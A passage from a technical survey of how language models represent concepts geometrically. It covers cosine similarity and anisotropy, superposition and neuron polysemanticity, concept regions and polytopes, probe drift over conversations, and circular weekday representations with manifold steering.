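A few very large coordinates can have a similar effect. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, although they differ in every coordinate but the first. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites findings that single coordinates in large language models reach magnitudes in the thousands, and that rescaling every coordinate to the same mean and spread makes cosine useful again. The causal inner product makes a related correction by giving less weight to directions in which the unembedding vectors vary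 a lot. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), the internal states of Mamba-130M, a small model that isn't a transformer, had an average cosine of 0.9999, which is an angle of less than one degree. Rounding these cosines to two decimal places would erase nearly all the differences between texts.

Vectors can lie in a narrow cone without a few directions dominating their variance. Holmström and colleagues found that two principal components held 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B at the layer they examined. In OPT-6.7B, trained mostly on English, the average cosine was equally high, but it took 3,477 components to reach 98%. Subtracting the average vector would therefore leave nearly all the variance in two directions in Qwen3-8B, but spread across thousands in OPT-6.7B.

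Such distortions can change a study's conclusions. Holmström and colleagues compared four measures of how much 21 models share representations between languages. One measure, which works in the space of the main principal components, gave the multilingual model XGLM-4.5B the same near-zero score as OPT-6.7B. But when the researchers trained the models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages, XGLM scored 0.55 and OPT 0.41. Another measure, which compares whole tables of pairwise similarities, had no relationship with performance on these tests. The measure based only on each activation's five nearest neighbours had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance, and the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for model size and family. So local distances can carry information about a model even when the average cosine is close to 1.

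Cosine similarity can also differ systematically from human judgement. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) that, in BERT, it understates how similar people consider frequent words to be, even after accounting for words with several meanings. Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, so it cannot reproduce a judgement that A is more similar to B than B is to A.

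Finally, cosines may depend on details of training that have no effect on a model's predictions. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proved this for simple recommender systems, which give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest from the dot product. If training penalises only the size of the combined predictions, we can stretch one dimension of the user vectors and shrink the same dimension of the item vectors by the same factor without changing any prediction. This is the invariance from the start of the section, with A restricted to stretching the axes. In a system with as many dimensions as items, one choice of stretching gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0, so each item is similar only to itself. Other choices give quite different similarities with the same predictions.

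Penalising the two tables of vectors separately gives a unique answer, but Steck and colleagues say it is an open question whether that answer gives the best measure of similarity. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, though they didn't test any. Their remedies include training a model directly on cosine similarity, as the makers of many sentence-embedding models do, and comparing items by the system's predictions instead of their vectors.

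### More features than dimensions

Angles can still have an effect inside a model. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly so. A model could therefore store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, where the presence of one feature changes the measured value of another.

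Suppose the features have directions a₁, a₂ and so on, each of length 1, and an activation is their sum, with feature j present in the amount z_j. Taking the dot product with aᵢ gives

reading of feature i = zᵢ + sum over the other features j of z_j cos(aᵢ, a_j)

The second part is interference. Three features can fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which makes the cosine between any two of them −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative readings correctly identifies the active feature. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, their readings drop to 0.5 each, and a little noise could hide one of them.

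Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. In compressed sensing theory, a good enough decoder can then recover the features exactly, even from overlapping directions, but only if there is no noise. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adversarial Concept Search* that real models lose information when the features they need to combine lie at narrow angles, and that this causes predictable errors.

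They turned the idea into a score, called compositional interference. For each feature relevant to a task, we add up the absolute cosines with the other relevant features and divide by the number of features. The score is the largest of these results:

CI = max over i of (1/n) × sum over j ≠ i of |cos(aᵢ, a_j)|

For two features, this is half the absolute cosine between them. We can calculate it from examples of each concept alone, without running the model on the combination.

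Lu and colleagues trained small transformers on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump left twice". Among models whose accuracy was neither very low nor nearly perfect, accuracy was lower on new commands with higher interference scores. They then tested questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They recorded one activation for "author of 1984" and another for "birthyear of George Orwell", and kept only cases in which the model could answer both parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between interference and accuracy on the combined questions was −0.855 across groups of questions. Results were similarly strong in OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

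A third task treated answering a question in another language as combining a fact with a language. The score came from an activation for the fact in English and a set of directions typical of text in the other language, such as Spanish. It predicted errors better than the baseline for every language in Llama-3.2-3B and two other models, except Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which had a lot of Chinese in its training data, may retrieve facts in Chinese directly instead of combining two parts.

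This is the best evidence in the section that ordinary angles have consequences, since the mathematics of the last step didn't require Euclidean cosines to predict errors. But raw activations fall into large clusters by type of prompt and task, and these clusters dominated the angles until the researchers subtracted each cluster's average. The correlation of −0.855 is also between group averages, so it exaggerates how well we could predict the answer to a single question. And the results on pretrained models don't show that narrow angles cause the errors, because less familiar facts might have narrower angles and also be harder to combine. A stronger test would be to widen an angle and check whether the error disappears.

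### Is superposition real?

Much of the original evidence for superposition came from neurons. Each feed-forward part of a model contains thousands of them. A neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, and the leading explanation was that networks have more concepts than neurons and must use the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

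In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was wrong. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find a well-known early example, in which a car feature in an image model seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata now calls this a misreading, because no later neuron uses that combination to recover the car. Changing the model's architecture, but not its size or training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of mixtures of unrelated ones.

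Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that about another 7% have two related jobs. Much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that come to detect related things during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations we count and on what we consider one thing. The second choice matters a lot, since a loose enough definition of "related" could make almost any neuron seem to have one main job.

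*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a prompt about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the author is John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap interpreted the outputs with the Jacobian lens, so they may have missed concepts that take several tokens to express.

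In Goodfire's technical study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) similarly found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have one role, or one that matters far more than their others, though some have several important roles. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the neurons they studied to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied that this result came from one model, and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This weakens the claim that each prediction depends on only a few neurons. It doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron has one job, which inneratom-ai planned to test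 separately.

Even if nearly every neuron responds to only one feature, superposition could still occur in the residual stream. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation that a neuron fires for unrelated things from the explanation that features outnumber dimensions. In a two-neuron layer, two features at right angles will both activate both neurons if their directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, even though there are no more features than neurons. Conversely, neurons that each respond to one feature can write to the residual stream along overlapping directions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream, where the need for space is greater, but little in the neurons, because interference everywhere would cause too much noise.

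Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, which makes 458,752 output vectors in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of them can be at right angles to each other, so most must overlap with others. Some of that overlap is harmless, because many neurons may add the same concept. We can't tell from the neuron studies how much of the rest is between unrelated concepts, which would cause interference.

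## Is a concept a point, a direction or a region?

Sorting activations by which of two centroids is nearer always gives the same answers as scoring them along one direction and applying a threshold. So when either method classifies texts well, we can't tell whether the model represents the concept as a point or as a direction.

The algebra is the same as for Gärdenfors's prototypes. An activation x is nearer to the centroid p than to the centroid q when

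x·(p − q) > (|p|² − |q|²) / 2

The left side is a score along the direction from q to p, and the right side is a constant. In the earlier example, the centroid was (4, 5) for the texts about boats and (1, 1) for the other texts, so an activation counts as about boats if x·(3, 4) > 19.5. Dividing both sides by 5, the length of (3, 4), gives the same direction and threshold as before, (0.6, 0.8) and 3.9. The new text at (2, 3) scored 3.6, below the threshold of 3.9, and it is closer to the other centroid (2.24) than to the boat centroid (2.83), so both methods class it as not about boats.

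We can't recover the centroids from the boundary, because many pairs of centroids share it. For example, the points (0, 8) and (−3, 4) give the same boundary as the original pair.

The point and direction accounts differ on how strongly an activation expresses a concept. An activation at (10, 13) scores 16.4, far above either boat text. If the concept is a direction, this activation expresses it very strongly. If the concept is a point, the activation is a poor example because it is 10 units from the boat centroid. To choose between the accounts, we need evidence about how strongly activations express a concept, or about what happens when we steer past the centroid.

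The equivalence also depends on how we measure distance. *Sparse ℓ1 and ℓ2 Center Classifiers* (2019) explains that the boundary is no longer a single flat cut if distance is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. For example, the activation (10, −2) is nearer to the boat centroid in straight-line distance, but when we sum the differences, it is 13 from the boat centroid and 12 from the other one. The boundary can also curve if we allow some concepts to be more spread out than others.

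### Several concepts at once

The algebra extends to any number of centroids. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), which introduced a method for learning categories from a few examples, notes that finding the nearest centroid c is the same as finding the highest value of

2c·x − |c|²

Suppose the centroids are (4, 5) for boats, (1, 1) for cars and (7, 1) for trains. Each concept's score is twice the dot product of the activation and its centroid, minus the centroid's squared length. The activation (2, 3) scores 5 for boats, 8 for cars and −16 for trains, so it is classified as a car. Each concept gets a convex region with flat sides, but no longer has a single direction. The direction to boats is (3, 4) from cars and (−3, 4) from trains.

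A language model's last step also picks the highest score, but its scores lack the −|c|² term. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, show that we can still describe this step in terms of distance if each token has a sphere instead of a point. For a token with unembedding vector W and an added constant b, which is usually zero, the centre is W/2 and the squared radius is b + |W|²/4. The winning token has the lowest value of

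|x − W/2|² − (b + |W|²/4) = |x|² − (W·x + b)

Since |x|² is the same for every token, the token with the highest score has the lowest value. In the earlier example, "river" had the unembedding vector (1, 0) and "piano" had (1, −2). Their centres are (0.5, 0) and (0.5, −1), and their squared radii are 0.25 and 1.25. The activation (1, −0.4) is closer to the centre for "river", but "piano" has the lower value because its sphere is larger.

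Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as the region in which one token scores highest, and a category such as "pet" as the union of the regions for "dog", "cat" and so on. Each token's region is convex, but the union need not be. They also use the regions' radii to find hierarchies. In the model Phi-2, distance alone could not separate words more general than "Dogs" from words more specific, but distance and radius together could.

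This use of the radii has a problem, because the model's predictions determine the regions but not the centres or radii. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector moves every centre but leaves all the probabilities and regions unchanged. Ma and Wolfinger's measure of hierarchy is based on the idea that the centre of a more specific concept should lie in the region of a more general one. The centre for "river" lies in its own region if we add (0, 0.5) to the vectors for "river", "lake" and "piano", but in the region for "piano" if we add (0, −1) instead. The radii may still carry information about hierarchy, but we would need to explain why training favours one version of the unembedding table over the others.

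### Regions built from attributes

Regions based on the nearest centroid don't overlap, so an activation can't be in the regions for both "eagle" and "bird". Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes regions that can contain one another. Each attribute has a direction d and a threshold τ, and an object with the vector v has the attribute if

v·d ≥ τ

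If an attribute requires a minimum value along some direction, the points that have it form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the overlap of the half-spaces for its attributes. Suppose that having feathers requires a first coordinate of at least 1, and hunting requires a second coordinate of at least 2. A robin at (2, 1) has feathers, a cat at (0, 3) hunts, and an eagle at (2, 3) does both. Adding an attribute can shrink the region but never enlarge it, so the region for birds of prey lies inside the region for birds.

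Like centroids, attributes give convex regions with flat sides, but only the centroid boundaries depend on which other concepts are included. Adding a centroid for "drone" may shrink the region for "bird", while the half-spaces for feathers and hunting don't move when we add other concepts.

Xiong tested the proposal on animals, plants, food, events and cognition, using words from WordNet, a database that records which concepts are kinds of others. The results supported a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a most specific concept above them both and a most general one below them both. But any table of objects and attributes, even a random one, produces a lattice, so the important question is whether the model's vectors recover the right table. The language model GPT-4o chose the attributes and filled in the table, so the test partly measures agreement between two language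 models.

Strict thresholds also work poorly for exceptions. Xiong's example defines birds partly by the ability to fly, which would exclude penguins. In practice, Xiong replaces each threshold with a gradual probability, so a penguin can still be a bird to some degree, but the region no longer has a sharp edge.

### Do models have such regions?

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (*On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, 2023) tested whether regions are convex in models of text, images, audio, human movement and medical images. They took two activations that a model assigned to the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between them, and ran the rest of the network from each point. The convexity score is the share of these points that the model still assigned to that class. The last layer gets a perfect score by construction, so only earlier layers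 are informative.

They also measured convexity along curved paths. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest route through these links between two members of a class, and counted how many of the activations on that route belonged to the class. A crescent-shaped region could score well on this test and badly on the straight-line test.

Regions were approximately convex in all the kinds of model studied, and further training on a set of labels generally made them more convex. The more convex a class's region was before this training, the better the model tended to recognise that class afterwards. These results support Gärdenfors's theory, but only for the classes in labelled datasets, such as types of image, so we can't infer from them whether a concept like justice has a convex region in a model that writes open-ended text.

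*From Directions to Regions* instead looks for regions without labels. The method describes each activation x in region k as

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise

where μ_k is the region's centre, the columns of W_k are ten directions in which its members vary, and z gives the activation's position along them. The researchers fitted up to 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions covered a single word, such as "National" in different contexts, while others covered a theme, such as films. Emotions took up several neighbouring regions. Gemma's regions tended to follow particular words and Llama's tended to follow meaning. But the regions got narrower as the researchers allowed more of them, especially in Gemma, so we shouldn't treat the number of regions as the number of concepts.

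The regions also gave a different way to steer. Instead of adding a direction, the researchers moved an activation part of the way to a region's centre:

x → (1 − α)x + αμ

With α = 0.5, the text at (2, 3) would move to (3, 4), halfway to the boat centroid. This method can't overshoot, because α = 1 puts the activation exactly at the centroid. In most settings it steered better than features from sparse autoencoders, typically with about twice the score for coherence and fit to the concept. This agrees with the MAxBench finding that position matters as well as direction, although the two methods also differed in how they found concepts.

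### Categories as polytopes

The theory behind the causal inner product covered contrasts such as male and female, but "animal" has no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to concepts without opposites by giving each one a vector with a definite length. The paper first transformed the unembedding vectors so that the causal inner product became the ordinary dot product.

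Suppose that after this step "dog" is (1, 0, 0), "robin" is (0, 1, 0) and "chair" is (0, 0, 1). The vector for "animal" is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Its dot product is 0.5 with both animals and 0 with "chair", so adding it to an activation makes the animals more likely without favouring either. If "dog" had the higher dot product, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "dog". The vector's length, about 0.71, is how far each animal word lies along its direction.

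If "dog" is the only mammal, the vector for "mammal" is (1, 0, 0). Subtracting the vector for "animal", (0.5, 0.5, 0), leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0), which is at right angles to the "animal" vector. Park and colleagues proved that, under their definitions, the vector for a more specific concept is always the vector for the broader one plus a part at right angles to it. They represent a category with several members, such as kinds of animal, as a polytope with the members' vectors at its corners. Three kinds of animal would make a triangle and four would make a tetrahedron.

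To test the theory, they estimated vectors for 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma-2B. Words left out of a concept's estimate still lay close to the predicted position along its vector, while random words lay close to zero. Adding a vector pointing from "plant" to "animal" raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by an average of 5.13. It changed the log odds of mammals against reptiles by an average of only −0.06, though individual pairs of words typically moved by about 1.2 in either direction.

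### The same geometry from nonsense

The right angles in the example don't depend on the meanings of the words. Suppose we make up two categories, "blegg", which contains "dog" and "chair", and "lant", which contains only "dog". The vector for "blegg" is (0.5, 0, 0.5) and the vector for "lant" is (1, 0, 0). Their difference, (0.5, 0, −0.5), is at right angles to "blegg". Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues used made-up categories like these in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* to argue that the geometry reveals very little about language models.

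Running the original code on categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each again produced right angles and polytopes. The same patterns appeared when random vectors replaced the model's unembedding vectors. The directions for joy and sadness also seemed to be at right angles, although we might expect them to be opposite.

High dimensionality explains much of the orthogonality and polytope structure found among concept vectors. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size, which is 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. The transformation used for the causal inner product pushes word vectors even closer to right angles, because it equalises the variance in every direction. Polytopes also arise easily. In so many dimensions, a random vector almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others, so nearly any small set of vectors can serve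 as corners.

In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments needed better baselines, but disputed the result for joy and sadness. Golechha and colleagues had plotted the emotion words without estimating a vector for joy. When Park estimated one, its cosine with sadness was 0.22, well above chance. This fits the theory, since joy and sadness are both emotions and should share a component.

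Park and colleagues used new baselines to distinguish between several explanations for the right angles. When they paired a concept with a randomly chosen parent, the right angles disappeared, so high dimensions alone can't explain them. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the right angles remained, because every word counted as a mammal, such as "dog", also counted as an animal. So they estimated each concept's vector from a separately chosen sample of 70% of its words. The right angles then disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

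This last test is good evidence that the geometry reflects meaning. A vector estimated from some animals also fits animals that were not in the sample, which would be impossible if the words had random vectors. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the results for left-out words or for steering either. But the polytopes provide no independent evidence. Park defended them as a consequence of giving concepts vectors with lengths, and acknowledged that real words are somewhat scattered around the corners.

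### Where the hierarchy comes from

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation for the surviving geometry. Words that are close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to occur near each other in text. After correcting for how common each word is, they found that this tendency falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps d between two words in the hierarchy:

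f(d) = α e^(−βd)

They then proved that vectors learned from such statistics separate broad categories before narrow ones. Suppose a word's similarity to itself is 1, to the other word in its pair ("bird" and "fish", or "flower" and "tree") 0.5, and to either word in the other pair 0.2. The variance along the direction that separates animals from plants is 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1. The variance along the direction that separates birds from fish is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The broader split has more variance, so it appears in an earlier principal component.

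Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec, a much simpler method that gives each word a fixed vector, and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B. Vectors can therefore form a hierarchy without a special mechanism for it, and the right angles need only be approximate. This explains how the geometry could arise, but the model may still use it.

The unembedding table also covers only single tokens. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied names such as "Babe Ruth" in the middle layers of four models. For chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia, they learned a separate linear map from child to parent for each level and subject area. They inverted the maps to get a vector for each parent. They assigned each child to the parent whose vector had the largest dot product with the child's activation, and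 tried to change the parent by subtracting one parent's vector and adding another's. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Subject area | Correct parent, averaged activations | Correct parent, learned maps | Successful changes, learned maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 41% | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 29% | 52% | 35% |
| People | 47% | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 35% | 93% | 57% |
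| Organisms | 44% | 72% | 57% |

For the comparison in the second column, the researchers averaged the activations of each parent's children. The comparison uses a dot product with this average, which omits the −|c|² term needed to compare distances. A fair test of centroids would include this term, so the weaker results in this column don't show that centroids fail.

The models used about 150 to 250 of their several thousand dimensions for the hierarchy in each subject area. Concepts were arranged similarly in each area, but the dimensions differed, so a model doesn't seem to have one general direction for moving from a concept to its parent. Sakata and colleagues could also sometimes read a hierarchy without being able to change it. On a set of examples shared by all four models, they found the correct parents of organisms in Qwen3 14B 80% of the time, but successfully changed them only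 12% of the time.

### Does a concept stay in place?

All these accounts are easier to apply if a concept has roughly the same position in every text. Hu and colleagues found that no single direction explains much of the variation in how prompts shift the activations for words, and concluded that each concept moves in its own way. But they used principal components, which normally leave out the average shift, and that shift may be large. The spread they reported implies that shifts were typically about 38 to 50 degrees from an average direction, while unrelated shifts would be about 90 degrees from it. Each prompt therefore pushed the words partly in a common direction.

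This helps explain why one steering vector can work for many words even though it doesn't reproduce the effect of context on any of them. A word's concreteness only modestly predicted how far it deviated from the average direction (rank correlations were between −0.21 and −0.41), and the prompts were short and artificial.

Longer contexts can have larger effects. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear probe to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. They recorded the activation at each possible answer and calculated a margin:

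margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

A positive margin means the probe generally ranks the factual answers higher. When the researchers told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a few reversed answers, the margin became negative. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Such a probe may therefore have detected the answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the true one.

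The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the new probe had to identify factual answers whether or not the instructions were reversed. They tested it during a conversation about whether the model was conscious and another in which the model described itself as a god. The probe mostly kept working on ordinary science questions, but the margin between factual and nonfactual answers reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective experiences).

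The direction still separated true from false answers about science, but answers about the conversation's topic switched sides. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role, and the probe may be tracking what is true for that role. In a scripted debate between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, the answers moved back and forth as the speakers alternated.

The effect was similar when another model had scripted the conversation, but much weaker when the text was a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction. Steering along the same direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A probe or steering vector that works at the start of a conversation therefore needs testing again later, with questions about what the conversation has covered.

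## Do some concepts lie along curves?

The days of the week are the standard example. In several language models, the activations for the seven day names lie in calendar order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, when projected onto the right two dimensions.

We should expect a circle if the similarity between two days' vectors depends only on how many days apart they are. Suppose the similarity is 1 for a day and itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. Because the week wraps around, the principal components are waves that rise and fall a whole number of times over the seven days. A wave that repeats k times has the variance

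1 + 2(0.6) cos(2πk/7) + 2(0.3) cos(4πk/7) + 2(0.1) cos(6πk/7)

This is 1.43 for k = 1, 0.32 for k = 2 and 0.25 for k = 3. (The case k = 0 is what all the days share, and subtracting the average removes it.) Two waves have k = 1, a cosine and a sine, so the first two components put day number d at

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

These are seven evenly spaced points on a circle. The similarities probably come from the training text. Nava and Wyart similarly traced hierarchies to words that occur near each other.

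### The weekday and month circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circles without looking specifically for days or months. They took sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped features whose directions had high cosine similarity, and plotted the activations each group reconstructed. Days and months formed circles in both models, and the years of the twentieth century did in GPT-2. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first reflected how strongly the group was active, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

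Two unrelated one-dimensional features would also fill a plane, so a two-dimensional plot doesn't show that a feature is two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues therefore called a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might vary independently, for example, and features for two dog breeds might never be active together, because a dog has only one breed. But the coordinates of a point on a unit circle depend on each other. If the first is 1, the second has to be 0, and if the first is 0, the second is 1 or −1. They scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on how hard each was to split, and the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

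They then gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 did about as well as guessing, although it has the same circles.

To test whether the better models used the circle, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to place each activation on it. They then moved the activation to another day's position and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, so the position on the circle was enough to determine which starting day the model used. In Mistral, they also tried positions throughout the disc and found that the answer depended on the angle.

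They also asked whether anything lies between the days. In a late layer of Mistral, "very early on Monday" was slightly to the Sunday side of Monday, and "very late on Monday" was slightly to the Tuesday side. This suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

### Fitting a curve and steering along it

Researchers join the centroids of the seven days into a curve with a cubic spline, a chain of cubic curves whose slopes and curvatures match where they meet. Because the week is a cycle, the last piece runs from Sunday back to Monday. The spline defines a function σ(u) that gives a point in the activation space for every position u around the week. Only seven of these points come from the data, and the smoothness of the spline determines the rest.

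For *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues fitted such curves in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions like "What day is four days after Monday?", recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32, and averaged the activations for questions with the same correct answer.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. The Hellinger distance between two such lists p and q is

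d(p, q) = |√p − √q| / √2

The distance between two lists is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no probability. The outputs also formed a ring, because the model gave most of its leftover probability to the days next to the right answer.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances along the output curve with both distances along the activation curve and straight-line distances between activations. They repeated this for months, letters ("What letter comes four letters after M?") and ages. The first two columns of numbers in the table give the correlations. The last two give results from the steering experiment described below, where lower numbers mean more natural outputs.

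| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, steering along the curve | Deviation, steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose the seven centroids were all equally far apart, with no ring. A curve through them in calendar order would still put Thursday about three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is. The output curve passes through the days in the same order, so the two sets of distances would agree almost perfectly. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order.

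The steering experiment is more informative. To move from an activation h₀ to another, h₁, the usual method takes a straight line:

(1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

Manifold steering moves between the corresponding positions on the curve instead:

σ((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

In both cases, t runs from 0 to 1. The researchers did this for every pair of values, including distant pairs such as Monday and Thursday, and stopped at 50 points on each path. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between those two days is only 0.22 from the centre.

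Probability jumped from the starting day to the final one on the straight path, but moved through the days in order on the curved path. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day. The deviations in the table are the summed distances between the outputs and the output curve. Steering along the activation curve reduced them by a factor of 2.8 on average.

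Some of this success is also to be expected, because the curve from Monday to Thursday passes exactly through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the model should answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". The researchers avoided this problem by also running the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring those activations to lie on the activation curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match), against 0.42 for a straight line. The figures were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages.

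A model can also form these shapes from its prompt, without having learned them in training. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model the sequence of words from a long random walk over the grid. The activations formed a curved sheet, and steering along one side of it changed the row while leaving the column almost unchanged.

### Seven spokes

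If the weekday curve is more than a line drawn through seven points, the positions between the days should mean something. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested this and found little evidence that they do. They fitted the same kind of spline in Llama 3.1 8B, but steered at layer 2, at the day's name in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They added the difference between a point on the curve and the centroid of the original day:

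x = a + σ(u) − c

As u moved steadily around the ring, the model's outputs stayed nearly constant close to each day and changed quickly between days.

The researchers also used a Jacobian, as in the Jacobian lens, to measure how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. This sensitivity was lowest at the seven days. Regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel, with higher sensitivity between them. In earlier studies, activations from real text tended to lie in such regions, so this pattern suggests seven separate states.

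The size of the effect depends on the direction of the change. For changes along the ring, the model was 3.7 times as sensitive at points between days as at the days themselves, and Mistral 7B was 6.7 times as sensitive. For changes in all directions together, the ratios were only 1.12 and 1.30. In GPT-2 XL, the pattern was clear only along the ring, where the ratio was 1.3. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands what causes regions of low sensitivity, or whether these regions reliably mark natural activations.

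Their tests of time of day don't depend on that assumption. If the ring represented time continuously, 24 hours would move an activation about 51° around it. They used sentences like "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 different hours. Early hours moved the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring.

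The researchers then changed the model's representation of the day's name in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". If the ring represents time, moving the representation halfway to the next or previous day should change the predicted time by about 12 hours. It changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. The researchers also found a different direction by comparing late and early times. A change of the same size along that direction moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model represented the time of day at that word, but not as a position on the ring.

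Something else might fill the gaps, so they looked at natural text. They took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day, and used about a third to find the plane of the ring. In the rest, activations for the same day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius. They then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The spread fell to 0.23, and the activations formed seven clusters. The context had mostly moved all seven days together without turning the ring. (Sentences that hedged between two days did not fill the gaps either.)

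### Why late steering looks smooth

Wurgaft and colleagues saw smooth changes where Gupta and colleagues saw steps, partly because the two groups steered at different depths. At layer 28, little computation remains before the model turns the activation into scores. Moving the activation from Wednesday to Thursday gradually lowers Wednesday's score and raises Thursday's, and softmax turns the scores into smoothly changing probabilities. The probabilities would change smoothly even if the model never used the positions in between.

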